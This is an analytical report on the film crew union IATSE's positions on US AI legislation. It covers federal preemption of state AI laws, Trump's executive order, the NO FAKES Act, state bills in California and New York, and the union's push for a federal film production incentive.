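Federal preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The NO FAKES Act would displace only state rules on digital replicas. In May 2025, House Republicans proposed a much broader ban in their budget bill, which would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that specifically regulate AI, without creating federal rules to replace them. States could still have applied their general laws, such as those against fraud. Because of the special procedure for budget bills, the Senate could have passed the ban with a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most legislation needs.

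### The ten-year ban

IATSE opposed the ban that month, before the House passed the bill. It argued that the ban would wipe out existing protections and leave AI policy entirely to a "historically gridlocked and slow-moving Congress". It said at least 31 states had adopted AI laws or resolutions in 2024, although resolutions often have no legal force. Its two examples were Tennessee's ELVIS Act and New York's AI Bill of Rights, but the New York measure was only a proposal.

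The union also said the ban threatened behind-the-scenes jobs. This was its weakest argument, because neither example would stop a studio from replacing its crew with AI. The ban also would not have affected IATSE's contracts, which remain its members' main protection. Crews would mainly have lost the chance of stronger state laws over the next decade.

Before the Senate voted, IATSE joined the AFL-CIO and 18 national labour organisations in a letter asking senators to remove the ban. In announcing the letter, IATSE listed problems that states had begun to address, including workplace surveillance, discriminatory hiring and job losses caused by algorithms. It also said it had been among the first American unions to oppose the ban publicly.

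In the Senate, Ted Cruz made the ban a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, the lead Republican sponsor of the NO FAKES Act, negotiated a five-year version with him but later withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the provision. Like the unions, 40 state attorneys general and a group of Republican governors had objected to the ban.

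Late that year, supporters of preemption tried again by seeking to add the moratorium to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which Congress almost always passes. Congress left the moratorium out, and IATSE and the other arts, entertainment and media unions applauded the decision. IATSE later said that Congress had "rejected overwhelmingly" the recent attempts to ban state protections. That fairly describes the Senate vote in July, but the defence bill proposal never got its own vote.

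### Trump's executive order

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so Trump relied on lawsuits and federal money. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate business in other states. He told the Commerce Department to identify the laws it considered too burdensome, and states that had them could lose part of their federal broadband funding. He also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

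Trump also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety. Until Congress passes such a law or a court intervenes, state AI laws remain in force. The order could still discourage states from adopting new ones, since a legislature would have to consider the cost of a lawsuit and the grants the state might lose.

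IATSE said it was "deeply alarmed", but it agreed with Trump that the administration should work with Congress on a national framework for AI and that federal policy was needed to ensure respect for copyright. It objected to blocking state AI laws before Congress had acted, which it called "an invitation for lawlessness", and to punishing states that had passed them.

IATSE and Trump also disagreed about Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The union praised the law, but Trump had singled it out in his order, saying it might force AI models to produce false results. IATSE also praised Florida's rules on deepfakes and political advertising, presumably to show that Republican states wanted to regulate AI too.

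### The White House framework of March 2026

In its National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, published on March 20, 2026, the Trump administration called on Congress to overturn state AI regulations and to protect people from unauthorised digital replicas of their voice or likeness. The framework left out protections against discrimination and unsafe uses of AI at work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails* (2026).

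Union leaders criticised both the call to override state laws and a plan to speed up permits for data centres. Labour scholars thought the replica proposal could strengthen entertainment unions in bargaining. Bloomberg Government did not quote IATSE, so these reactions are not evidence of the union's own position. The three AI bills IATSE named in its July 2026 lobbying report deal with training data and labelling, not preemption.

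The MPA (2026), the trade association of the major film studios, welcomed the framework and praised the administration for acknowledging disagreements over unauthorised AI training. Crews would probably lose more from giving up state workplace protections than they would gain from the framework, because they have less use for a replica right than performers do.

Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, said that without legislation, unions must win protection "contract by contract, court by court", and only about 10 per cent of American workers have a union. IATSE's film crews have one, so the lack of federal workplace rules is less serious for them than for most workers.

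### One national rule or fifty

The case for a single national rule is strongest for AI models, which developers sell across the country. A developer can't easily train a separate model for each state, so it may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, even in states whose voters never chose them. Large companies can afford lawyers to help them follow 50 sets of rules, but a start-up may not be able to. Trump made much the same argument in his order.

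Uneven state rules could also hurt film workers. If California restricted the use of AI in animation and Georgia did not, a studio might move the work to Georgia. IATSE's director of Canadian affairs, John M. Lewis, has raised a similar concern, saying that companies with members on both sides of the border may use an AI technology in one jurisdiction and not in another. A strong national standard would at least remove the incentive to move work between states.

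IATSE does not dispute the value of a national standard, but it argues that Congress has not produced one, so overriding state laws now would leave no rule at all. The record so far supports the union, since Congress has enacted none of the AI bills it has backed. The states have moved faster, and IATSE wants Congress to learn from their laws when it writes its own.

### Whether support for the NO FAKES Act is consistent

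SAG-AFTRA (2024) told its members that the 2024 version of the NO FAKES Act would "largely preempt" state laws on digital replicas "to create a workable national standard". The AEMI coalition of unions, which includes SAG-AFTRA and IATSE, endorsed that version and later applauded Congress for keeping the AI moratorium out of the defence bill.

The two positions are consistent if the unions object to removing state laws without replacing them. A singer in Tennessee could have lost state protection for her voice under the House's ten-year ban, with no federal protection to replace it. The NO FAKES Act would give her a federal right to sue and preserve her existing state claims. Blackburn took the same position in 2025, saying that Congress could not block the states until it had passed federal protections.

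IATSE's statement on the December order fits this principle well, but its May 2025 statement is harder to reconcile with the coalition's position. In May, the union objected to giving a slow-moving Congress sole authority over AI. The NO FAKES Act would give Congress similar authority over many digital replicas, since states would have little room to fill gaps in it.

The principle also leaves open how good a federal law must be before it can replace state laws. Passing the White House framework would count as action by Congress, but it might remove more protection than it provided. One solution would be a federal minimum that states could exceed, as they can with the minimum wage. IATSE's call in December for fair AI regulation "at all levels" suggests that it would prefer this approach. The union has never promoted the NO FAKES Act in its own name, so any inconsistency is more between its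 position and those of its coalitions than within its own lobbying.

### Bills in California and New York

While the international union defended the states' right to regulate AI, one of its locals supported California's AB 412, which would let copyright owners ask the developer of a generative AI model whether it had trained the model on their works. The developer would have 30 days to reply with a list. If it failed to comply, the owner could sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater, and each further day of delay would count as a new violation. The bill's author agreed that developers should get 30 days' notice to correct a mistake before an owner could sue.

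SAG-AFTRA, the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of supporters from June 2026 includes the Art Directors Guild (IATSE Local 800) but not the international union. By then, the Assembly had passed the bill 45 to 16, and a first Senate committee had approved it 6 to 2.

Local 800 had an interest in AB 412 because its members include illustrators, some of whom own the copyright in the art they make outside work. The Concept Art Association told the committee that developers had trained AI on thousands of illustrators' personal and professional work without consent or payment. An illustrator could use the bill to find out whether developers had trained AI on her work, if she had registered it with the US Copyright Office. Usually only the studio could ask about art she had drawn for a film.

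Opponents included technology trade associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. A coalition of them argued that the requirements were impractical and would burden smaller AI companies most. They also noted that California already requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data.

Existing federal law also limits what states can do for IATSE, because the Copyright Act preempts state laws that create rights equivalent to copyright. The committee's staff thought AB 412 would probably avoid this rule because it neither prevents training on copyrighted works nor requires developers to pay for it. They were less sure whether a court might find that the bill obstructed the Act's broader purposes. A state law requiring permission and payment for training, as IATSE wants, would face a much more serious challenge. The union therefore needs Congress or the courts to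 meet its main copyright demands, even if states remain free to regulate AI in other ways.

A second California bill, SB 947, would bar employers from relying only on an automated system to fire or discipline a worker. If they used one to help make the decision, they would have to tell the worker and have a person verify it. The labour commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors would enforce the bill, and workers could not sue under it. The Assembly approved it 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, sending it to Governor Gavin Newsom, according to *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. Newsom vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

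The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, and McNerney's announcement did not mention IATSE. The bill would help a crew member whom a scheduling program had wrongly marked as absent, but not an illustrator whom a human producer decided to replace with an image generator.

New York's S.7422-A addressed that problem more directly. It and its Assembly counterpart, A.7634, would have denied the state's film tax credit to productions that used AI in a way that displaced workers. Smith & Moses' *A7634* notes that the Assembly bill also covered autonomous vehicles. The performers' union SAG-AFTRA argued in its 2023 *Here are the bills the union is supporting* that film incentives exist to create jobs and should not subsidise their replacement. SAG-AFTRA did not name IATSE as a partner, and the bill should not be counted among IATSE's campaigns. Both bills belonged to the 2023–24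 session, after which sponsors have to reintroduce any bill that has not become law.

Such a rule could give crews more protection than any of the federal AI bills IATSE has endorsed, because a producer would risk losing public money by replacing them. But it would be hard to enforce. Producers hire a new crew for each film, so a producer who never hires an illustrator could say that nobody had been displaced.

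### Loeb and the federal production incentive

Loeb wrote about AI in IATSE's *Official Bulletin* at the start of 2026 but did not mention any legislation. He expected AI to be the most profound technological advance so far and hoped it would bring progress in medicine and on hunger and climate change. He wrote that the union would speak for workers in government and in bargaining. He advised members to tell the union when an employer planned to use AI for work in their department and, if they could do the work with the new tool, to "claim it and do the job".

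His own appearances before federal lawmakers in 2026 concerned jobs lost to production abroad. At a March hearing in Burbank held by Senator Adam Schiff and Representative Laura Friedman, both California Democrats, he called for a federal incentive to bring film and television production back from countries that offer generous subsidies. IATSE's *President Loeb Joins Federal Lawmakers at Hearing to Level Playing Field* quotes him as saying that members had lost "tens of thousands of jobs" in a few years. That is compatible with the 16,000 full-time equivalents in IATSE's federal agenda, since several short film jobs may add up to one full-time position. The union's account of his remarks also covers media mergers but does not mention AI.

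President Trump endorsed a federal film production incentive on September 1, and IATSE welcomed his support, according to *IATSE Backs Trump's Push for Federal Film Production Incentive* (2026). On September 24, members of both parties introduced the Motion Picture, Television, and Entertainment Revitalization Act. Its Senate sponsors included Schiff and the Republican Tim Scott. *MPA, Unions Back 'Motion Picture, Television, and Entertainment Revitalization Act'* (Winslow, 2026) lists the studios' association, Paramount, NBCUniversal and several unions among its supporters. IATSE and the studios agree on this issue, but not on how to divide money from AI training.

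The bill would give productions a tax credit worth 20 per cent of eligible US wages, and up to 30 per cent for some projects. It would cover feature films, television pilots and television seasons that cost more than $1 million. Lang (2026) explained in *New Federal Film Tax Credit Proposal Includes Animation* that, to qualify, an animated production would have to do at least 75 per cent of its animation, measured by cost, in the United States. Neither Lang nor Winslow mentions any condition on the use of AI.

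Even without one, a credit based on wages would give studios some reason to keep people. If a studio paid an eligible designer $100,000 and got $20,000 back, her work would cost it $80,000. An AI system that cost $90,000 would be cheaper than the designer without the credit but more expensive with it. If the AI system cost only $10,000, it would be cheaper either way, and the credit alone would not require a studio to employ any particular number of people. The animation rule, as Lang describes it, concerns where the work takes place.

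In November, Loeb spent two days in Washington urging members of Congress to pass the film and television jobs bill before the end of the year. Michael F. Miller, who directs IATSE's film and television department, went with him. The bill is IATSE's "foremost federal legislative priority", according to the Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE Leaders Urge Congress to Pass Film and Television Jobs Bill* (2026), and Loeb called it "the most significant jobs bill in entertainment history". The account of the meetings does not mention AI.

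The bill gained more than 60 new co-sponsors that month (Manfredi, 2026, *Federal Film Tax Incentive Momentum Grows With Over 60 New Co-Sponsors*), but it was still in committee on November 19, according to *Film Tax Credit Bill Gets a Lame Duck Push* (Henderson, 2026). Like IATSE's AI bills, it will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it.

### A technology officer and the Mozilla partnership

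IATSE kept working on AI while Loeb focused on the incentive. In October 2026 it appointed Jillian Arnold as its first Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer. Arnold is a video engineer who has worked on the Oscars and on broadcasts of NASA missions. She was president of Local 695, which represents sound, video and projection workers in Hollywood, and chaired the union's AI subcommittee during its 2024 contract talks with the studios.

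Arnold's work will include contract negotiations, training, and federal and state policy, according to Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE's First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved in the Creation* (2026), which quotes The Hollywood Reporter. Loeb said in IATSE's announcement that she would represent members in the United States and Canada "as we navigate public policy and workplace challenges". Her appointment, less than a year before the studio contract expires, gives the union a dedicated official who can connect its lobbying with what happens on set.

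On December 4, IATSE announced a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit that works on trustworthy AI. They plan to study how AI affects entertainment workers' jobs, crafts, working conditions and privacy, and then develop practical ways to protect them. Ziyaad Bhorat, a vice president at Mozilla, said that the technology industry had mostly dealt with studios and famous performers, and that change needed to happen "below the line".

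The research could strengthen IATSE's case to lawmakers, which has relied more on predictions about AI than on measurements of the work its members have lost to it. Arnold said the partners could develop "evidence-based approaches" and hold technology companies accountable. IATSE and Mozilla have not yet announced a timetable for the study or proposed legislation.
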